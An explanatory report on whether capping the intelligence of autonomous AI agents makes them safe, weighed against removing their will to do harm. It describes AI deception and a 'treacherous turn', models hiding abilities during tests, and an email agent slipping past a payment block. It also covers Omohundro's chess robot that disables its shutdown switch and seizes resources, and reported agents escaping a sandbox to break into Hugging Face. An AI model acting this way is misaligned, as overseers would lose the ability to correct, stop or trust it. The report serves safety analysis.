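# Does limiting the intelligence of autonomous goal-seeking systems make them safe?

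## What a goal-seeking system needs in order to do harm

An autonomous goal-seeking system is a machine or computer program that chooses its own actions to reach an objective, with little or no human approval. Driverless cars, some trading programs and some uncrewed spacecraft fit this description to varying degrees. So do AI agents, programs in which a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) browses websites, runs code and operates other software. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, releases of such agents accelerated sharply in 2025, and the agents became more autonomous.

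Many proposals for keeping these systems safe assume that a system is safe if it lacks either the will or the ability to do harm. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025) identifies the intention to harm as the crucial danger and adds that the harm will not happen if the AI lacks the capability for it. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini make the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, asking separately whether AI systems might seek power and whether they might obtain it.

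People who agree that a system needs both the ability and the will to do harm disagree about which to limit. Some would reduce its ability by capping its intelligence, and others would remove the will. A third group would leave its intelligence alone and limit what it can physically do, as engineers do with uncrewed spacecraft.

### Goals, autonomy and will

A goal-seeking system chooses its actions by how well they serve an objective. A satellite navigator does this in a small way when it compares routes by arrival time and works out a new one after the driver misses a turn. A washing machine does not, because it runs a fixed programme. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) roughly defines an artificial agent as one that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and behaves in whatever ways it believes will best achieve those goals.

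Uncertainty makes choosing necessary. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), a paper on control engineering, points out that with perfect knowledge of a system and its surroundings, engineers could program every step in advance. The paper therefore treats a system as autonomous only with respect to a set of goals and subject to a set of uncertainties. In arguments about safety, autonomy usually means how far a system acts without a person approving each step. A car's navigation system has almost no autonomy, because the driver turns the wheel. The same route planner in a driverless car has a great deal, though it is no more intelligent.

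Will is a system's tendency to choose harmful actions, either because its goal is harmful or because it is indifferent to harm while pursuing another goal. It doesn't imply feeling. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces some dangerous behaviour to a decision criterion, a policy, a set of available actions and an environment, which together can produce harm without anger, fear, ambition or resentment. A route planner whose only objective is to save time would send lorries past a school as the children come out if that were the fastest route, because its objective doesn't include the children's safety.

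*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a sudden loss of control in which the AI need not be intentional, only competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe. Under the definition used here, though, such a system has the will to do harm if it chose the plan and gave no weight to the harm. This broad definition makes the will harder to remove, because removing hostile goals is not enough. The objective must also give weight to whatever people would mind losing.

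### Intelligence, knowledge and reach

Ability is everything that lets a system bring about an outcome, and it has three parts.

Intelligence is skill at working out which actions or ideas will succeed, given what the system knows. If two chess players know the same rules and openings and have the same time on the clock, the one who finds better moves is more intelligent at chess. Luuk (2026) makes this comparison exact in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Two systems get the same accessible knowledge and computing budget, and each submits a ranked list of hypotheses for every task. A test accepts or rejects each hypothesis, and the score is the weighted share that pass, with more weight on the higher ranks. For example, if three hypotheses carry weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the first and third pass, the system scores 4 out of 6.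 The more intelligent system is the one with the higher expected score over many tasks in that field. Because the definition only ranks systems against each other within a field, it does not by itself supply an absolute level at which to set a limit.

Knowledge is the information and know-how that a system can already draw on. A dull thief who knows the PIN can empty a bank account that a brilliant thief without it cannot. Luuk separates knowledge from the other parts of ability by counting only what a system can read with its initial access. This excludes facts that it could get only by running an experiment or breaking in somewhere. Luuk counts a break-in as a gain in what the system can do, which then adds to what it knows.

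Reach is the set of actions a system can take in the world through its tools, permissions, machinery, energy and contact with people. A skilled driver who knows the road still cannot steer from the back seat. Luuk calls reach "control", which can be confusing because the same word elsewhere means people's control over an AI. Contact with people counts as reach even when it looks harmless, because a program that can only print text for one reader can still persuade that reader to act.

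Luuk argues that a system that can neither act nor communicate has negligible effect on the world, no matter how much it knows or how well it reasons. But a system with low intelligence can still do damage if it has good instructions and the right access. This difference is an assumption of Luuk's model, not a measured result, though it is hard to dispute. A cap on intelligence therefore eliminates a system's ability to cause harm only when the harm requires intelligence.

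### Reaching zero and falling short of it

A system needs both the will and the ability to do deliberate harm. The chance of such harm is the chance that the system has the will, multiplied by the chance that it has the ability if it has the will. If either chance is zero, the product is zero, so eliminating either the will or the ability is enough to prevent deliberate harm. Lowering either chance without bringing it to zero only makes harm less likely. The figures below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

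| Invented case | Chance of will | Chance of ability | Chance of deliberate harm | Expected cases among 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 10% | 20% | 2% | 20 |
| Ability cut to a quarter | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Will cut to a tenth | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 2 |
| Both cuts | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| Ability at zero | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Cutting ability to a quarter makes each system a quarter as likely to do harm. If a thousand such systems run independently, the expected number of harmful cases falls from twenty to five, and the chance that none of them does harm is still below 1%. That reduction is a large gain if people can repair the harm, but even one case is too many if nobody can reverse it.

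The arithmetic also assumes that will and ability are independent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis partly supports this. As stated in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, it holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A cap on intelligence therefore offers no assurance about goals. But a system's choices depend on its options as well as its goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which virtually any consequentialist objective (one that ranks actions by their outcomes) leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. The same objective can then be harmless in a weak system and harmful in a strong one. If, again with invented numbers, ability rises from 20% to 60% and will rises with it from 10% to 50%, the chance of harm goes from 2% to 30%. With a fixed will,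 it would have gone to 6%. The paper concludes that avoiding catastrophe with such objectives requires limits on capability. How closely the objectives of trained systems resemble those in the proof is an empirical question.

It is also difficult to show that a system has no capability or no propensity to do harm. Safety testers do look at the two factors separately, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends tests for dangerous capabilities and further tests for a system's propensity to use them. Researchers don't all classify the factors the same way, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists power seeking among the dangerous capabilities. The larger difficulty is proving that a capability is absent. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers argue that a system is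 acceptably safe, and one of its sample claims is that "the model cannot perform X harmful capability". The Singapore agenda acknowledges that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also finds no clear consensus on which capabilities and propensities an AI would need to escape human control, or on the thresholds at which they become critical.

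### Accidents and misuse

The premise covers only deliberate harm by the system. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, lists three ways dangerous capabilities could cause mass harm: malicious people, misaligned systems (whose goals depart from what people intended) and system failures. Only in the second case does the harm come from the system's own goals.

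A system can do harm by accident, without any will of its own. A driverless car that mistakes the pale side of a lorry for open sky will drive into it while pursuing the goal its makers gave it. Bengio grants that a small mistake may kill somebody, but he sets accidents aside because getting rid of humanity would take many actions, coordinated over a long period and perhaps across many AIs. His argument is persuasive when each mistake can do only limited damage, but less so for a system that runs something large or unstable. Luuk mentions the possibility of an experiment that unintentionally starts a runaway process.

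In misuse, a person supplies the will to do harm, and the system adds its ability to theirs. If the system in the first row of invented figures had no will of its own but was used by someone determined to do harm, the chance of harm would be 20%, ten times the figure for the system acting alone, unless it refused to help. Refusal can fail, because, as Bengio points out, when a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safety training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes blocking bad actors' access to dangerous capabilities by securing the weights and adding safeguards in training and deployment. The 2026 Singapore agenda reports a steep rise in misuse incidents over the preceding year, especially in cyber attacks and sexual abuse material.

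### Bostrom's two classes of method

Bostrom gave the field its usual classification of safety methods in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He starts from what economists call the principal–agent problem. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies illustrates it with a house hunter who hires someone to find and negotiate for a house. The hired agent wants the fee, does not have to live in the house, and knows better than the client how hard he looked. Bostrom's "control problem" puts an AI in the agent's place. Its makers can limit what the system can do, which he calls capability control, or shape its goals, which he calls motivation selection. Bostrom holds that whichever they use must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it may be impossible to constrain.

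Capability control comprises four methods:

- Boxing restricts the system's contact with the world, either physically or by narrowing the flow of information in and out.
- Incentive methods arrange the surroundings so that cooperation pays. In one version the system values secret strings of numbers, which its keepers hand over one at a time and destroy if it tries to seize them. If misbehaviour always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string, and cooperation less than 1%, a system that maximises its reward will cooperate.
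- Stunting limits the system's intellectual faculties or its access to information, for instance through slow hardware or a small memory.
- Tripwires are tests and detectors that shut a project down when the system crosses a line, such as a threshold of ability.

Capping a system's intelligence is a form of stunting, and limiting its reach is a form of boxing. Both belong to the same class of safety measure, although their advocates are rivals. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) was an early proposal to cap intelligence by restricting computing power and memory, or by limiting the system to human performance on chosen tasks. Bostrom doubted that a system could be stunted enough to be safe and still be useful. An ability tripwire is one way to enforce a cap.

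Removing the will is a form of motivation selection, though one case is hard to classify. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, so no motive is selected at all. A commenter on *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, thought that a clever system that is not an agent might count as capability control instead. In this report, the Scientist AI counts as removing the will, because its designers mean to keep its understanding of the world intact. Bengio and colleagues also mention milder measures for systems that do pursue goals, including narrowing their knowledge to one field, reducing the scope of their actions and restricting them to short-range plans.

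| What the method limits | Example | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Less computing power and memory, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose | Goals; any harm that takes only known recipes and access |
| Knowledge | Data from a single field, such as peptide chemistry | Goals; permissions; skill at inferring the missing facts |
| Reach | No network connection; a second person's approval for sensitive actions | Goals; intelligence; influence over the people it still talks to |
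| Will | The Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues | Intelligence and knowledge; accidents; misuse by people |

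## The case for capping intelligence

Advocates of a cap argue that intelligence differs from the other things a safety method can limit because a system can use it to get around the other limits. A system can infer facts that its makers withheld and reach a forbidden result through a series of permitted actions. If its goal is harmful, it can notice when people are testing it and behave well until they stop. Limits on what a system knows and can do, and checks on its goals, work only while the system is not intelligent enough to defeat them, and a cap is meant to keep it below that level.

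Suppose a company lets an AI agent use its email and calendar but blocks it from making payments. A weak agent that needs to move money tries the payment system, fails and stops. A stronger one reads two years of email, notices that the accounts clerk pays any small invoice with the right reference number, and sends one. The engineers blocked the routes they could think of, but being good at working out which actions will succeed largely means being good at finding routes nobody else thought of. Capable agents have already got past real barriers. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), a Brazilian news report, recounts that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

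Advocates of a cap also argue that people can't reliably supervise a system far more intelligent than they are. For example, a club chess player might have to approve every move a stronger player makes and veto any that sets a trap. If the other player is slightly stronger, the supervisor will spot most traps and can follow an explanation of the rest. If the other player is a grandmaster, the supervisor will approve traps he can't see and veto harmless moves that look odd. He has the same authority in both games, but the gap in skill is larger in the second. Advocates therefore want to limit the gap between a system and its supervisors, which means the cap can rise if the supervisors improve.

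There is some evidence that supervision is already under strain. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe AI behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge to safety testing. They call for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its abilities. They add that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human staff may struggle to verify the oversight. This evidence shows that supervision gets harder as models improve, but not how large a gap in intelligence people can manage. The case for a cap also assumes that tools for supervision will improve more slowly than the systems they monitor.

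Bostrom's account of deception, summarised by Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), suggests where a cap might go. A system with a harmful goal at first shows it, because it doesn't understand that anyone is watching. At some level of intelligence it realises that it benefits from looking harmless, which Bostrom calls "the conception of deception". From then on, its good behaviour is no evidence that it is safe. Once it is strong enough to stop pretending, it makes what he calls a treacherous turn. Capping a system's intelligence below the level at which deception begins would keep tests informative. However, models that recognise tests may already be partway to that level, although recognising a test is far from deciding to cheat on it.

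### Artificial stupidity

Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed the most literal cap, a machine built with a person's limitations. They took the name "artificial stupidity" from the deliberate mistakes that programmers put into chatbots and video games. In a shooting game, for example, a computer opponent may miss its first shot so that the player learns where the danger is. They wanted to limit an artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities, in the same way and hold it at or below the level of an average person. Without deliberate limits, they argued, it could become a superintelligence, greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every field, and people could lose control of it.

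They went through the resources of the brain one at a time and looked for a matching limit on the machine.

| Resource | Human figure they use | Limit they suggest for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | At most 10^15 bits, at one bit per synapse | As little as 10^7 bits (just over a megabyte); more than 10 gigabytes is unsafe |
| Working memory | About seven items at once | Two or three pointers to stored items |
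| Time to take in a complex image | Up to 100 milliseconds | A similar artificial delay |
| Time to make a choice | Rises with the uncertainty among the options | Rises in the same way |
| Operations per second | At most 10^17 | Fewer than a person, though a count alone is insufficient |

The storage limit is deliberately far below the human figure, because they thought a machine with permanent access to an encyclopedia the size of English Wikipedia, then about 12 gigabytes compressed, would be superintelligent in quality. That limit restricts knowledge, while the limit on choosing is closer to a limit on thinking. It copies Hick's law, a finding from psychology that the time a person takes to choose increases linearly with the information in the choice. A choice among eight equally likely options carries three bits and a choice between two carries one, so the machine would take about three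 times as long over the larger choice.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy saw that a limit on operations per second would not be enough. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and nothing guarantees that the brain's methods are efficient, so a machine with better methods could outthink a person while using fewer operations. They drew on Bostrom's distinction between a system that thinks as people do but much faster, a system that thinks better, and a large group of lesser minds that together outperform any individual. Slow hardware limits speed, but to stop a machine from thinking better than people, they wanted designers to specify its algorithms and structure as well, and to give it human biases.

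Several of the biases are on the list because of what they would prevent. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things will take, would stop the machine from planning a takeover successfully. Functional fixedness, the habit of seeing only the usual use of an object, would stop it from using tools maliciously. The spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others are watching, would make it behave the same under light supervision as under heavy supervision.

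The case for giving machines human biases is weaker than the case for limiting their hardware. People sometimes carry out successful coups despite the planning fallacy. Conservatism, another proposed bias, would preserve a machine's original values whether they were good or bad. Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that some biases produce irrational behaviour and that designers would have to add them cautiously.

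They also considered how a capped machine might escape its cap. It might buy computing power online or rewrite its own code, so they suggested encrypting the source code and building in a rule against rewriting it. It might instead persuade a person to change the code, but they argued that a machine of at most human intelligence would lack the superhuman powers of persuasion needed. This is the clearest example of the general argument for a cap, because the limit on intelligence protects the other safeguards. But the cap rules out only superhuman persuasion, and fraudsters of ordinary intelligence persuade bank customers to hand over their savings every day.

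The paper is less useful against large groups of capped machines. A thousand systems, each no more intelligent than a clerk, could divide up a task that no single clerk could manage. In the Hugging Face break-in, according to Exame, about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 of them took part. A cap on each system's intelligence would have to be combined with a limit on how many systems can work together.

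Trazzi and Yampolskiy list other weaknesses themselves. They assume that the first general intelligence will be a neural-network imitation of the brain. Preventing self-improvement may be very hard, and a system under such heavy constraints may be unable to show general intelligence at all. They also note that a full description of human limits would include which questions a person can answer in a given time and what answers the person would probably give. Anyone who had that description could build a machine that passes for human in any conversation, so writing the complete cap is at least as hard as building the machine it is meant to restrain. Designers would have to settle for separate limits on separate abilities. The proposed numbers are also out of date, since the largest language models now take up far more than 10 gigabytes and can recite a good deal of an encyclopedia from memory.

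### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

A cap need not apply to every system. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe autonomy, generality (the range of tasks a system can do) and intelligence as dangerous when combined. One way to avoid the combination is to build "intelligence-bounded systems", which can do many kinds of tasks without supervision but have deliberately limited intelligence.

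The argument focuses on systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy because a system that lacks one of these is easier to control. A program that plays Go far better than any person and chooses its own moves has no generality, so it can't turn to email or money if someone blocks it. A system that gives expert answers on any subject but acts only when asked leaves a person to decide whether to follow its advice. An AI office assistant that handles hundreds of different jobs alone, with the judgement of an ordinary clerk, makes mistakes that an ordinary manager can recognise. A system with all three properties can look for a way around an obstacle in any field without waiting for approval, and may choose one that its supervisors don't understand.

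Only systems that are both general and autonomous would need a cap, which makes it less drastic. Developers could still build very intelligent systems that lack autonomy, such as the Scientist AI proposed by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, or that work in only one field.

One reason to limit intelligence instead of autonomy is that autonomy is easy to add later. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent when a programmer connects it to tools and feeds its answers back to it as new instructions, which takes little money and no permission from the model's maker. Much of a model's intelligence comes from training, which at the frontier takes a very large number of specialised chips. A developer can therefore mostly control how intelligent a model is, but must rely on every later user to keep its autonomy low. This advantage of limiting intelligence is only partial, because users can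 also improve a model's results by training it further or letting it reason for longer.

The Singapore Consensus gives the idea limited authority. Its organisers say it is not a policy document, so its contributors have not called for anyone to impose a bound. It also lists defining clear red lines for loss of control as work still to be done.

### Treaty limits on training compute

Nobody can test the intelligence of a system before it exists, but a developer can estimate how much arithmetic its training will take. Some treaty proposals therefore limit training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation on two numbers. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Training compute also depends on chips that are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from few manufacturers,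 so inspectors have something physical to count.

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could go ahead under monitoring. Members would also have to bring under supervision any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a common type in AI data centres.

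The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running continuously would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in about two years. A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore do a small training run quickly, but not a large one. Someone who hid a hundred such clusters and found a way to combine their work could do the large run in about a week, which is why the draft depends on tracking chips as well as on the ban.

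Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, sets the limit much higher. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* also treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as dangerous in combination. He proposes ceilings of 10^27 FLOP for training a system and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. The second ceiling addresses Trazzi and Yampolskiy's worry about hardware, since a model of fixed quality becomes more powerful if it thinks faster or runs as many copies at once. That ceiling is still high, equal to the output of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

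Aguirre's training ceiling is a thousand times the institute's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. That is twenty times the institute's limit and one-fiftieth of Aguirre's. Neither limit is based on a measurement of when systems become dangerous. The institute leaves a wide margin because it expects better training methods to produce more intelligence from the same amount of computation, which would make any fixed limit less effective. Its draft treaty also restricts research into such methods.

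Existing law uses thresholds less strictly. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but it does not limit how large a model developers may train. According to Business Standard, developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents.

### OpenAI's proposals of November 2026

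Most advocates of caps had been people outside the companies that would have to obey them, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would share. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he had already published an essay on 6 September arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals people intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

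Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques used to make modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a very large program to predict text. He therefore tracks progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. As the score falls, models gain abilities nobody specifically trained them to have. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives his example from mathematics. OpenAI had been setting its models open problems for more than a year, and after it upgraded one of the models, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another.

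Pachocki's forecast is an argument for agreeing on a limit before anyone knows what lies beyond it. He expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to keep getting worse. He suggests that AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027. AI will probably help with monitoring too, but he doubts the help will come fast enough. The general argument needs a premise about supervision, and his forecast supplies it. He has unusually good access to the evidence, but outsiders can't check most of it.

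He proposes that, by the time anyone first uses such models, developers should agree on how to evaluate them and how to attack each other's arguments that a model is safe. Developers should also commit to common limits, set using perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Developers would stop at the agreed limit, build a better monitor, show that it works, and then go on to the next limit.

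Rosario (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki names no first limit and no date on which it would take effect. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and Exame cautions against reading that range as the ceiling he wants the industry to adopt. No other company had signed up when he published.

Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows, and as people become more capable. Separately, they want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the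 first threshold, the test would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can observe and understand what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that a careful company does not lose out to a careless one. They cite OpenAI's pause in training in September as an example of the disadvantage of acting alone. OpenAI has an obvious interest in rules that would slow its rivals along with it, and the same post calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". That interest doesn't make the argument wrong. OpenAI has also accepted a disadvantage by publishing its perplexity scores, which competitors can use to judge its progress.

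The post leaves most of the hard decisions to others. It sets no ceiling and gives no unit for measuring how far a system is ahead of people. Perplexity, which Altman and Brockman favour for the thresholds, measures how well a model predicts text, so a score doesn't by itself show how much cleverer than a person the model is. They leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but don't name a body to make that decision. The post also proposes no penalties for companies that cross a limit and no inspectors to detect violations. This is weaker than what OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023, which, according to Business Standard, was international oversight with independent inspections and possible restrictions on deployment. Writing on X, in comments quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman himself called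 the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. He expected monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the near term, and the question of how much smarter than people AI should become to arise soon afterwards.

The treaty drafts contain definite numbers, and the institute's draft has a plan for verifying them, but the numbers measure computation and so limit intelligence only indirectly. OpenAI's proposals are closer to a limit on intelligence itself, but nobody could yet violate one because they don't set a number.

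### Why a perfectly aligned system might still need a limit

Altman and Brockman would keep a limit on superintelligence even if developers aligned it perfectly and it had no will to do harm. Their reason is that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They don't develop the point, but elsewhere in the post they say they want to protect people's agency and freedom and humanity's control over its own future. On this view, people can lose something important even if every decision turns out well.

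Suppose a city council asks an autonomous goal-seeking system how to run its hospitals, schools and water supply. The advice is always good, but after ten years no councillor or official can follow the reasons for it. Every time the council has rejected the advice, the results have been worse, so the council now accepts it. The system's goals are good for the city and it has taken no power from anyone, yet elections no longer affect how the city runs. Limiting its permissions wouldn't help, because it only gives advice. If it were only somewhat more intelligent than the officials, they could follow its reasons, and the council could sometimes choose an option it preferred even if the result was worse.

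Capping a system's intelligence also protects people if they wrongly believe it is perfectly aligned. To find out whether it is, they have to examine what it does and why. Beyond a certain gap in intelligence they can't, so nobody can establish that the system is perfectly aligned, even if it is.

If a system were far beyond every human expert, only another AI could give a competent second opinion on its decisions. One objection to a cap is that people already depend on decisions they can't follow, and a patient who doesn't understand a surgeon's reasoning is usually right to trust it. But other surgeons do understand that reasoning, and they can give a second opinion or evidence in court.

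A harder objection to answer is that a perfectly aligned system would aim to keep people in charge, if that is what people want. It would then explain itself, leave real choices open and hold back where its advice would crowd out human judgement, so an outside limit would add nothing. A defender of the limit can reply that people would have only the system's assurance that it was holding back. So the disagreement is partly about what "aligned" includes and partly about whether people should rely on a system to limit itself.

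Some of Altman and Brockman's conditions for raising the limit fit their argument better than others. If a limit is needed even with perfect alignment, then growing confidence in alignment can't be enough to justify raising it. Growth in human capabilities is a better reason, because supervisors with better training and tools could follow a cleverer system, and the gap between them would stay the same as both improved. Pachocki's milestone fits this reading, since a better monitor lets people understand more of what a model is doing.

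## The case for removing the will to do harm

People who would rather remove a system's will to do harm than limit its intelligence agree with their opponents that an intelligent system can find ways around the limits people set. They conclude that as long as a system has a reason to get past a limit, the limit holds only until that system, or a later one, is intelligent enough to defeat it. A system with no such reason doesn't look for a way past, so it can be as intelligent and useful as its makers like. More intelligence may even make it safer. For example, a driverless car that gives weight to pedestrians' lives does less harm as it gets better at predicting where they will step. Altman and Brockman would limit intelligence even in a system with no will to do harm.

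In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) thought it hopeless to block every way a system could change itself, and wanted designers to put their effort into its goals. If engineers put barriers around the system's code, it treats the barriers as problems to solve. If they give it an aversion to changing itself, it can build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer of software on top of its code and change that instead.

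His argument is strongest against limits that don't reduce a system's intelligence, because he was describing a system that is already "truly intelligent and powerful". A cap on intelligence is meant to prevent such a system, but it is difficult to maintain because every developer has to keep to it for as long as the danger lasts.

### Omohundro's chess robot

A system can do harm out of indifference, so leaving malice out of it doesn't remove the will to do harm. Omohundro (2008) used a chess-playing robot to make this point because nobody expects one to do harm.

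Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives a robot a single objective, to win as many games as possible against good players. A rational system takes the action with the highest expected score, weighting the score of each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot expects to win 10,000 games if it keeps running, and that there is a 10% chance its maker will unplug it for good tomorrow. If it does nothing, it expects 9,000 wins. If it spends a week disabling the switch and loses 20 games, it expects 9,980, so disabling the switch is the better move. If its maker would keep trying to unplug it, stopping him permanently scores higher still, and nothing in the objective gives his life any weight.

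The same calculation favours gathering resources. More computing power would help the robot win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it could raise its score by breaking into computers and robbing banks. Copying itself to other machines would also help, because losing any one of them would then matter less. It would resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allows some exceptions to this resistance. For example, a system might accept a new goal if the alternative were being shut down.

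A real system might be too inconsistent to reason like this, but Omohundro expects systems to become more consistent as they improve themselves. He gives the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who would keep paying for trips without ever being better off. A system that can examine its own design has a reason to remove such inconsistencies, whatever kind of program it started as.

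Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, and he says a system will act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them". The argument holds only if the system can foresee its own shutdown, can act to prevent it, and has a goal that more time and resources would always help it achieve. A chess program that can only output legal moves fails the second condition, however well it plays. An AI agent with a long-running task and access to a company's computers could meet all three.

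He proposes giving systems goals that include other people's interests. He compares the unmodified robot to a sociopath obsessed with chess, and observes that laws usually keep human sociopaths from causing harm. He therefore wants laws and enforcement for autonomous systems as well as these goals.

### Özkural's benign goals

It is hard to write a goal that includes everything people care about. In *Godseed* (2014), Eray Özkural, an AI researcher then working on a system that only answers questions, examined eleven goals that someone might give a very intelligent autonomous system, several of them chosen because they sound noble. The table gives six of his cases.

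| Goal | How it could go wrong | A repair he considers |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve and spread life and culture | Kills large numbers of people to protect the biosphere | Already combines two aims, which he thinks makes it the best on the list |
| Maximise the number of free minds | Fills the universe with identical small minds | Require variety and minimum standards for a mind |
| Maximise wisdom | Tortures people to measure their tolerance of pain | Aim for a fair society that becomes wise collectively |
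| Maximise energy production | Turns the Earth into a furnace and a fuel dump | Run it under control, like an automated energy ministry |
| Survive | Treats every other intelligent being as a threat | Aim for the survival of everyone |
| Maximise capital | Wages wars and subverts governments | Aim for everyone's prosperity |

In most of these cases the system maximizes one quantity and gives no weight to anything else. Özkural meant to rank the goals from benevolent to malevolent but found no clear line between them. He prefers selfless goals to selfish ones and mixtures of goals to single goals, with added constraints such as a fixed region of space, an energy budget, or a rule against interfering with other agents.

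Even so, he thinks people greatly overstate the danger. An intelligent system need not be an agent, and an agent need not be fully autonomous, so Omohundro's analysis covers only some designs. More intelligence should help a system understand ethics and avoid accidents. Heavy industrial robots have already killed people, and he argues that only a highly intelligent robot could react in time to save a life.

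He also objects that the argument for human extinction combines several doubtful claims: that a mind picked at random would probably be unfriendly, that a roughly human set of values would go badly wrong, that an AI would suddenly and massively increase its own intelligence, and that the resulting AI would not respect people's right to exist. If the argument needed all four claims and each independently had an even chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 6%. At one in ten each, it would be one in ten thousand.

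The multiplication is sound for that particular story, but it has little bearing on smaller harms or other routes to large ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed no sudden leap in intelligence. Özkural is right that nobody has to build autonomous agents, but companies now build them in large numbers. His belief that intelligence improves ethics also confuses knowing what people consider wrong with caring about it. Fraudsters usually know that people consider fraud wrong, and they commit it anyway. His own survey supports part of Omohundro's case, since he concludes that nobody can know what a much greater intelligence would do with the goals we write for it.

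### Sharing human aims, or deferring to them

Developers mostly try to give current systems acceptable goals by training them on human text and then using reinforcement learning, which adjusts them towards behaviour that earns high scores from people or an automatic grader. When this works, the systems are no longer indifferent to harm.

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can fail. The score used in training may leave out something that matters, like a law with a loophole. Or the score may be right, but the system may learn a different goal that earned the same score. A customer-service model might learn to please customers instead of solving their problems, and nobody would notice until a customer was happy with a wrong answer. Özkural adds a problem that better training wouldn't solve. People's aims conflict, and a system that served them faithfully would also serve the greedy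 and the power-hungry.

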